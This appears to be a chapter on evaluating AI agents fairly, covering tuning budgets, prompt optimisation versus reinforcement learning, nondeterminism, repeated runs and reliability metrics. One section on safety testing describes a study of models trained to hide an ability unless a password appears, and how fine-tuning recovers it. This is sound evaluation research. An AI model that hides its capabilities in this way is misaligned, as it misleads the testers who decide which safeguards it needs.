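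Trained agents benefit from luck in the same way if their developers choose the checkpoint or the hyperparameters by test score. The comparison then favors whichever side tried more versions. If both sides tried equally many, the inflation partly cancels. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, relied on this cancellation when comparing two methods of writing prompts. For each method, Chen took the five prompts with the best training scores and reported the one that did best on the test, following a rule from an earlier study. Chen calls the scores optimistic but considers the comparison fair because the same rule applied to both methods. The comparison is roughly fair, though a method whose five prompts vary more in score still gains more from the rule. A score chosen this way would also have an unfair advantage over the score of an agent tested in only one version.

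### Held-out tasks and what they cost

Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and taking the final score from held-out tasks, because the chosen prompt's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Rerunning the chosen prompt on the original tasks would remove only part of the inflation, since the prompt may happen to suit those tasks.

When there are few tasks in total, holding some out for the final test makes the score noticeably less precise. With 60 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a score is 6.5 points. If researchers use 30 of the tasks for tuning, the score on the other 30 has a standard error of 9.1 points, and they also have less information for choosing the prompt. They can instead divide the tasks into five groups, choose a prompt using four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has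 served as the test. Every task then counts toward the final score. But this score estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt works, not how well any one prompt works, since different rounds may choose different prompts. For a trained agent, this method can also require five complete training runs.

Held-out tasks also lose their value if someone sees the final score, rewrites the prompt and tests on them again, because they have then become tuning tasks.

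*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) re-examined earlier reports that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. The earlier studies had used many more labeled examples to choose the prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful, those prompts did only slightly better than randomly chosen ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with the additional examples. The additional examples were therefore part of the tuning budget, even though they never appeared in a prompt.

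IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In Chen's results, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on the questions used to choose its prompt, but 51.5% on the test. Chen attributes such gaps to the chosen prompt having scored well partly by luck, and to tuning questions that don't represent the test well. The reported budget is consistent with 20 candidate prompts and 30 tuning questions, so luck alone should explain at most about 17 of the 45 points. Much of the rest is probably because the test deliberately includes kinds of instructions that the tuning questions lack.

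More tuning can make the final result worse. When Chen tripled the search budget on a set of mathematics questions, the score on the tuning questions rose but the test score fell.

### Plotting the score against the budget

A single pair of tuned scores doesn't show how much the result depends on the amount of tuning. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues instead plotted the expected best score on the tuning tasks against the number of versions tried. They found several published comparisons that would have reached a different conclusion with more or less computation.

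The curve needs no additional runs. Sort the scores of all *B* versions from lowest, *v*₁, to highest, *v_B*. The expected best score from *n* random tries is

Σ *vᵢ* × [ (*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ ]

The bracketed term is the probability that version *i* is the best of the *n*. For example, the five prompts in the earlier illustration of prompt sensitivity scored 34%, 51%, 55%, 58% and 62%. Suppose that five hyperparameter settings for a trained agent score 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 70%.

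| Versions tried | Expected best, prompted agent | Expected best, trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 60.4% | 65.8% |

The prompted agent does better for someone who tries only one version, and the trained agent does better for someone who tries three or more. The last row is below the best observed scores because the formula allows the same version to be drawn twice.

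The winning scores on these curves are still partly due to luck, so researchers with few tasks should also report the held-out score of the version chosen at each budget. If one training run takes as much money or computing time as 200 prompt tests, the horizontal axis should show money or computing time, because plotting the number of tries would hide most of the difference.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

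Software can now rewrite prompts. *GEPA* (2025), by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of automatic prompt improvement with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same open model, Qwen3 8B, with prompt improvement changing only the prompts and reinforcement learning only the weights.

GEPA begins with a simple prompt and runs it on three training examples. A language model then reads the prompt, a record of the runs and written feedback on the results, and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set of tuning examples. It keeps every prompt that is among the best on at least one of these examples, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and chooses the next prompt to revise from this pool. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a single early success. Finally, GEPA returns the prompt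 with the highest average score on the tuning examples.

The baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Çağatan and Zhao used in their gridworlds. GRPO training used 24,000 attempts at each task. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
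| HoVer: finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics questions | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| **Average** | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

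GEPA's average lead of 6 points over GRPO comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its lead averages 0.7 points. GRPO led by 6 points on AIME, a difference of nine answers out of 150.

HotpotQA and HoVer are also the tasks where the written feedback probably helped most, because it listed the articles that the model still had to find, while GRPO received only a number. Agrawal and colleagues see such feedback as an advantage of their method, which is fair if the feedback is available in practice. But the result doesn't show that changing prompts works better than changing weights when both have the same information. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly warns that success with few attempts may reflect richer feedback.

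Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. They counted GEPA's attempts only until it found its best prompt, which took 678 on IFBench, but counted all of GRPO's. With GEPA's full budget, the ratio is between 3 and 13. However, most of GEPA's attempts were tests of prompts on the tuning examples, and GRPO's count apparently leaves such tests out, since its 24,000 attempts are exactly 500 training steps of 48 attempts each.

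A bigger concern is whether GRPO had enough tuning. It raised the HotpotQA score by only one point. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values for three hyperparameters by hand, and they note that other studies have trained with up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of all the model's weights, but they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though longer training might have narrowed it.

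Prompt tuning can also improve a trained model. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested this on a difficult version of HoVer. Reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4%, running GEPA on the trained model afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and alternating between the two during training gave 21.2%. Comparing a tuned prompt with a trained model that keeps its starting prompt therefore leaves out the strongest option, which is to combine training with prompt tuning.

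### Later tests of automatic prompting

Chen re-ran GEPA and compared it with a much simpler method, in which a language model sees a few random examples, writes a prompt, and keeps it if it beats the previous best. With GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.1% over the six tasks, but the simple one used 55% fewer attempts and cost 32% less. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA, while the simple method did better on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. Most of the results come from single runs, so the tie is approximate. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) also matched or beat GEPA with a simpler method, which repeatedly revises one prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Chang and Chen found GRPO had an advantage on some tasks.

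In Chen's re-run, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% on AIME with its starting prompt. This is 20 points higher than its starting score in the GEPA study, and higher than its score there after either GEPA or GRPO. The two studies' starting scores on the four non-mathematical tasks agree within about two points. Some difference in setup, perhaps in how long the model could reason, seems to have affected the AIME score more than either GEPA or GRPO did.

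Automatic tuning can also make a prompt worse. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six tuning methods, not including GEPA, three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each method tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions. On 100 held-out questions, 49% of the 72 final prompts did worse than the plain starting prompt.

On one task, however, all six methods raised the score, from 68.0 to as much as 74.8. The task required graded assessments in a structured data format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a result on a DeepSeek model that fits this explanation. GEPA raised accuracy on 250 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8% with a prompt that told the model to give only the final answer in a box. By contrast, *Compile as Hypothesis*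 (2026) found no statistically significant accuracy gains on leading reasoning models, and six ways of improving prompts tied on 190 very hard problems.

Before any tuning, Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 prompts and comparing the best with the starting prompt on 20 held-out questions. They treat a gain of more than 2 points as a sign that tuning is worthwhile. This threshold separated the one task where tuning succeeded from the other three in their data, but it would be a poor rule for pass-or-fail tasks. With 20 questions and a success rate of 50%, the best of ten equally good prompts would appear to gain about 17 points by chance.

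### PromptPO: tuning a program instead of a prompt

In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write the agent's policy as a Python program. Their method, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro descriptions of the observations, actions and rewards, but not of how actions change the environment. The model writes ten programs, and the software runs them all. The model then receives the best program's results, writes a reflection on them, and produces new programs. The model's weights never change, but the final program has gone through repeated testing and selection, so PromptPO is closer to a trained agent than to a first-draft prompt.

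PromptPO matched or beat the best of several reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as many environment steps. The 15 apparently include two grid worlds that neither PromptPO nor the algorithms solved. It did poorly on simulated robots that require fine control of each joint. The averages cover three training seeds per environment, which is few for algorithms whose results can vary widely.

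As in the Crafter comparison, counting environment steps leaves out pretraining. In one case PromptPO reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze. They also created new grid worlds with unexplained cell types. They call the comparison "intentionally asymmetric" because they want to know how far pretraining can replace practice.

### When weak prompting hides a capability

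In safety testing, too little tuning is often the more dangerous error. If a model fails a test of hacking skills because of a poor prompt, its developer may release it without the necessary safeguards. Testers use the term elicitation for getting a model to show what it can do, and under-elicitation for falling short of that.

Agrawal and colleagues showed how badly a prompt can hide a model's ability. They reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for prompts that lowered scores without removing any necessary information. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the answer placeholder instead of an answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, so ordinary careless prompts should do much less damage.

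*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes a checklist from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for serious failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also guard against data leakage and report methods that didn't work. According to AISI, good elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would. AISI also considers the skills and resources of different attackers, so the right amount of tuning depends on which attackers the test is about.

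The techniques in AISI's summary do not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning can serve as a reference point for them, because it may bring out abilities that prompts miss. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, tested this on language models with known abilities. The researchers trained the models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and so did writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. This ranking may not hold for ordinary tests, because models trained to hide an ability may differ from models that merely have a poor prompt.

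Suppose a prompted model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and 60% after fine-tuning on other tasks of the same kind. The prompt may have missed half of what the model could do, or the training may have taught it something new. If a few dozen examples are enough for the increase, the first explanation is more likely. Either way, 60% is the more useful figure for a developer worried about attackers who can change the weights. If fine-tuning adds nothing, the prompt was probably adequate, assuming the fine-tuning was done competently.

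Testers who worry about under-elicitation can search as hard as they like for a good prompt on tuning tasks, then report its score on held-out tasks. The worry therefore doesn't justify reporting the best score that any prompt got on the test tasks.

### Setting an equal budget

Which method does better on an equal tuning budget can depend on whether the budget is measured in passes through the data, time or money. Chen compared a prompt-writing model trained with PPO with the same model left untrained, which wrote prompts and kept the best. On one set of tasks, the PPO version scored 48.7% after 30 passes, and the untrained version scored 44.3%. The untrained version reached 48.6% after 100 passes, which took 14.7 hours instead of PPO's 6.7 but cost $5.90 instead of $9.98 because it ran on a cheaper processor. PPO is therefore better with equal passes or limited time, but the untrained version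 can reach nearly the same score for less money. Chen did not run PPO for 100 passes, so its score at that point is unknown.

The right unit for measuring tuning effort depends on the claim, as it does for practice. A budget in money should include the hours people spend on prompts and hyperparameters. Both sides should use the same tuning tasks and receive the same feedback, unless the study is comparing different kinds of feedback. Researchers should log every version they try, including the ones they abandon, and decide how to choose the best version before they look at the held-out tasks. They should report the untuned and tuned scores for each side. It also helps if someone experienced with each method tunes it, since an expert achieves more than a beginner in the same time.

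An equal tuning budget can still be too small for one of the methods being compared. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a limit of 250 model calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. A comparison at 250 calls would have mostly measured the starting prompt.

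Earlier tuning is harder to count. The default settings of a well-known training algorithm may reflect years of other people's experiments, and a prompt may come from earlier work on a different model. Such prompts sometimes transfer well. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than handwritten prompts on both benchmarks when used with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving every model the same tuned prompt may therefore look fair even though the prompt was tuned for only one of them.

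## Repeated runs of one agent

An agent with a fixed prompt, harness and checkpoint can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), most papers on agents report a score from a single run per task. More runs reduce the effect of chance on the score, but they can't make up for having too few tasks.

### Where the variation comes from

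Agents that use language models rarely play the same way every time, since their runs can differ by chance at any temperature above 0. Some trained networks also choose their actions at random. The environment can add more chance, such as the cards in Blackjack or a new map in every game of Crafter. A network that always takes its highest-valued action in a game without chance plays the same episode every time, so one run per task is enough.

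Results on tasks that depend on outside services also vary for less obvious reasons. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, request limits, time-outs, retries and inconsistent scoring. To separate such effects from the model's own variation, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call.

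A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

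The order of additions can change between requests because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software divides up its additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason nearly all hosted language models give varying answers at temperature 0. The server would repeat its calculation exactly if it received the same set of requests, but no customer controls what other customers send.

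These rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, which put "have" ahead. The researchers ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a small model that reasons at length, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics questions had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the standard deviation fell to zero. Two models that write shorter answers varied by only about 2 points even with 16-bit numbers.

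Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel parts of the processor finishing at different times. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical results. The experiment with 12 setups fits either explanation, because both the batch size and the hardware varied between runs.

Engineers can make a model's output exactly repeatable by writing software that adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has a drawback, and that a new processor, driver or software library can still change the results. Repeatability doesn't make a score more accurate. A repeatable agent that fails a task will fail it in every run, even if it would have succeeded in most runs at the temperature its users choose. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable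 Coding Agents* that lowering the temperature changes what a test measures and doesn't make the estimate of the original quantity more precise.

### How one different word changes a run

A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so once two runs differ in one token, all their later probabilities can differ too. Suppose rounding changes one token in 1,000 on average. A reply of 100 tokens would then come out the same 90% of the time, but an episode of 10,000 tokens would come out the same only about once in 22,000 runs.

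Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same software issues. For one model, the two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both positions are very early in an episode that can take many thousands of tokens.

In one example at temperature 0, the agent had to change a class called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed which file contained the class and searched only that file. It guessed correctly but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the issue.

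One pair of runs can't show whether the different wording at token 94 caused the failure, because the runs also had thousands of later opportunities to diverge. A better test would restart the agent many times from each version of that sentence and compare the success rates.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer. This is very likely true of the paths agents take, but less certain for pass-or-fail results. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%. An agent that almost always fails a very long task therefore has little variance in its results, however much its failures differ. Reliability does seem to fall with length. Across 23,392 episodes, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than proportionally as tasks became more complex, where complexity includes both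 duration and subject.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 software issues

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software issues, using three open models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a much larger model that its developer, Mistral, also fine-tuned for coding. They tested each model at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0 in each of two harnesses, for a total of 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 issues, which gave 60,000 attempts.

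One harness, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal harness, so none of the models had trained in it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it to train the model. The table gives the average percentage of issues solved per run and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
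| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than 3 points about one time in six. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points, some of which may be due to chance.

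The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of six cases, and never lower. This is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make the scores stable, but weaker evidence that it makes them less stable, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter of its value.

Newer agents also give different results from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five runs per task for five agents, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of the tasks had both passes and failures. Counting each agent's tasks separately, the agents passed 180 tasks in their earliest run and failed 68 of those at least once in the other four runs.

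An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual test cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its overall score varied by only about 1 point on a scale of 100. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not in others.

Five runs also give only a rough idea of which tasks are unstable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and the task will then look stable. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks, results varied on 25% of the tasks. In a second series of runs on 50 of those tasks, results varied on 46%.

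When a comparison uses few tasks, luck on one of them can create an apparent lead. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from a single task, where the difference was 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead fell to 0.0035.

### Qwen3-32B and its trained version

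The comparison between Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview sets a prompted agent against a trained one with the same pretraining.

The trained model leads 34.4% to 23.9% in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures but trails 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature 0. Run-to-run variation can't plausibly explain either result. Each average covers ten runs, so the standard error of a difference from this variation is only about 0.7 points, and even the smaller gap of 3.1 points is about four times that. A researcher who tested only at temperature 0 to make the results more reproducible would have concluded that training made the model worse.

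The order reverses only in R2E-Gym, which is surprising because DeepSWE-preview was trained in that harness. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview leads by 15 points at the recommended temperatures and by 4 points at temperature 0.

The reversal comes almost entirely from the trained model, DeepSWE-preview, which lost 15 points in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, while Qwen3-32B lost less than 2. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that its training rewarded attempts made at a higher temperature, so its behavior suits those conditions.

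Giving both agents the same temperature can put one of them at a disadvantage. If the comparison is meant to show which model to use, each agent should run at the temperature its users would choose.

Repeated runs don't correct for a poor setup. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues when run in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and both figures are precise because they come from ten runs. Part of the gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per attempt in nano-agent and only 100 in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 solves about as many issues as DeepSWE-preview when run in R2E-Gym, and twice as many when run in nano-agent.

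### One success or every success

An agent that succeeds in half of its runs may be fine for someone who can try again and useless for someone who can't. Two measures distinguish these situations. For one task, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the agent's true success rate on the task is *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

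pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

With *k* = 1, both are simply the success rate. Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from *n* recorded runs, *c* of which succeeded. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the standard estimates are

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs in which every run failed, and the second is the share in which every run succeeded. Computing either fraction requires at least *k* recorded runs.

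Suppose an agent succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and *k* is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs from the ten, 20 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Four contain only successes, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%. Putting the observed rate of 40% into the earlier formulas would give 78% and 6%, but those estimates are biased because they can count the same run more than once.

The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Calculating it from the average success rate instead can give a badly wrong result. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has an average success rate and a pass^3 of 50%, but cubing the success rate gives 12.5%.

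GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks of tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, show the same pattern. It succeeded in 61% of single attempts and solved 25% of tasks in all eight attempts. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, it would have solved only 2% of tasks all eight times. Its successes were therefore concentrated on tasks that it solved reliably. *Beyond pass@1*, which cites the result, labels the 25% "pass@8", although the figure is pass^8, so it's worth checking which measure a paper used.

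The two measures can differ widely. The next table gives some percentages for the agents already described. The rows come from different benchmarks and harnesses, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

| Agent and tasks | All five runs succeed | Single run | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, software issues | 15.5 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, software issues | 49.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
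| Claude Sonnet 4.6, professional tasks | 13.8 | 19.3 | 27.6 |

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude from the first two agents that stronger models are more consistent, but consistency also depends on the harness. With five attempts in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of the issues at least once, 25 percentage points more than with one attempt. It solved nearly the same share in a single attempt in nano-agent, so R2E-Gym seems to have made it less reliable on many issues it could solve.

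A claim about what users get from one attempt needs pass@1. A claim that an agent can do a task at all needs pass@*k*. This measure also suits programmers whose tests can pick out the working attempt, and safety tests where an attacker needs to succeed only once. If nobody can recognize the successful attempt, pass@*k* overstates what the agent delivers. A claim that an agent is dependable enough to process refunds unsupervised needs pass^*k*.

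The choice between these measures can determine whether training appears to help. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 tasks from five areas of business. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by between 4 and 15 points in each area. With five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost vanished. On pass^*k*, the trained model was more clearly ahead.

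They think training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and enabled it to solve few new ones. This fits the data, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions can solve the same tasks. For a company that can check answers automatically, five attempts by the untrained model might be cheaper than training, but the trained model is the better choice for someone who gets only one attempt.

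No successes in a few runs is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. If its true success rate is 10%, it will fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time.

### More runs or more tasks

An agent's score varies because its runs on the same task differ and because some sets of tasks are harder than others. To see how much each contributes, suppose a study draws *N* tasks at random from a large pool and runs the agent *K* times on each task.

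On task *i*, the result of one run is the agent's true success rate on that task plus an error:

result = θ*ᵢ* + *e*

Let *w* be the average variance of the errors, called the within-task variance. Averaging *K* independent runs divides it by *K*. The true rates θ*ᵢ* also differ between tasks, and their variance, *b*, is the between-task variance. More runs on the same task don't reduce it. The average result on a randomly drawn task therefore has a variance of *b* + *w*/*K*. The score is the average over *N* independently drawn tasks, which divides the whole sum by *N*:

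variance of the score = (*b* + *w*/*K*) / *N*

The standard error is the square root of this. It has the same form as the earlier formula for several models with several runs each, with tasks in place of models.

For example, 30 tasks might have a between-task variance of about 0.15 and a within-task variance of about 0.10, as they would if the agent succeeded 89% of the time on half of the tasks and 11% on the other half. The last column applies if only these particular 30 tasks matter, in which case the between-task variance drops out and the variance is *w* / (*NK*).

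| Runs per task | Standard error for the whole pool | Standard error for these 30 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 0 |

Five runs cut the error by more than half if only these 30 tasks matter, as they would for a company with 30 fixed reports to produce. For a claim about this kind of task in general, five runs cut the error by less than a fifth, and even unlimited runs would leave an error of 7.1 points.

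Five runs on each of 30 tasks make 150 runs. Running 150 tasks once each would reduce the standard error for the whole pool from 7.5 points to 4.1. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly conclude that, with a fixed number of runs, it's best to use as many tasks as possible and repeat runs only when no new tasks are left. This assumes that a new task takes no more resources than another run on an old one, and that the aim is an average score, since measuring pass^5 requires at least five runs per task.

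Treating all 150 runs as independent tasks would be another case of pseudoreplication, and it would also give a standard error of 4.1 points for the 30-task study. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5, which is too small by a factor of about 2.9. The problem gets worse as researchers add runs, because the incorrect standard error keeps shrinking while the real uncertainty about the pool hardly changes.

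A study needs at least two runs per task to estimate the between-task variance *b* and the within-task variance *w* separately. For a task with *c* successes in *K* runs, the estimated within-task variance is *c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)), and the average of this over the tasks estimates *w*. The variance of the observed success rates includes both *b* and run noise of *w*/*K*, so subtracting *w*/*K* from it gives an estimate of *b*.

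The SWE-bench results allow a rough check of the numbers in the example. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs on 500 issues in R2E-Gym corresponds to a within-task variance *w* of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. For pass-or-fail results, *b* and *w* add up to about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate. At 34.4% that sum is 0.23, so the between-task variance *b* is also about 0.11. If the 500 issues are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is about 2.1 points for a single run and about 1.6 for the average of ten runs. The published standard deviation of 1.5 points measures only how much the runs vary on these 500 issues.

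Prompted and trained agents may need different numbers of runs. If a trained network always behaves identically in a game without chance, its within-task variance is zero, so the study can use all its additional runs for the language model.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses how much of the variation in single results comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = *b* / (*b* + *w*)

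In the example with 30 tasks, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. This is also the correlation across tasks between two runs of the agent. If the ICC is 1, every task always gives the same result, so a second run adds no information. The agent has the same chance of success on every task when the ICC is 0, and a single run then does not show which tasks suit it.

Mustahsan and colleagues brought this measure from psychology and medicine to language-model agents in December 2025. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in two sets, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has three levels of difficulty and requires reasoning, calculation and tools, while FRAMES requires combining facts from several documents. Another language model judged the answers. The within-task variances in the table are calculated from their published figures.

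| Questions | Model | Success rate | ICC | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES, 50 questions | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

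On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC is twice as high as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret this as a dramatic improvement in consistency, although GPT-5's results on a given question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, so its results were consistent, but they differed so little between questions that its ICC was low. A low ICC can therefore mean that an agent is erratic or that the tasks are about equally hard for it, and the within-task variance is needed to tell which.

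They also argue that, when a developer replaces one agent with another inside a larger system, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. FRAMES is a counterexample. GPT-5's ICC was much lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher. With 64 runs per question, the standard error of that difference on these 50 questions is about 0.7 points, so the gain isn't a product of lucky runs. A developer might still prefer the steadier model if the rest of the system can't handle unpredictable answers.

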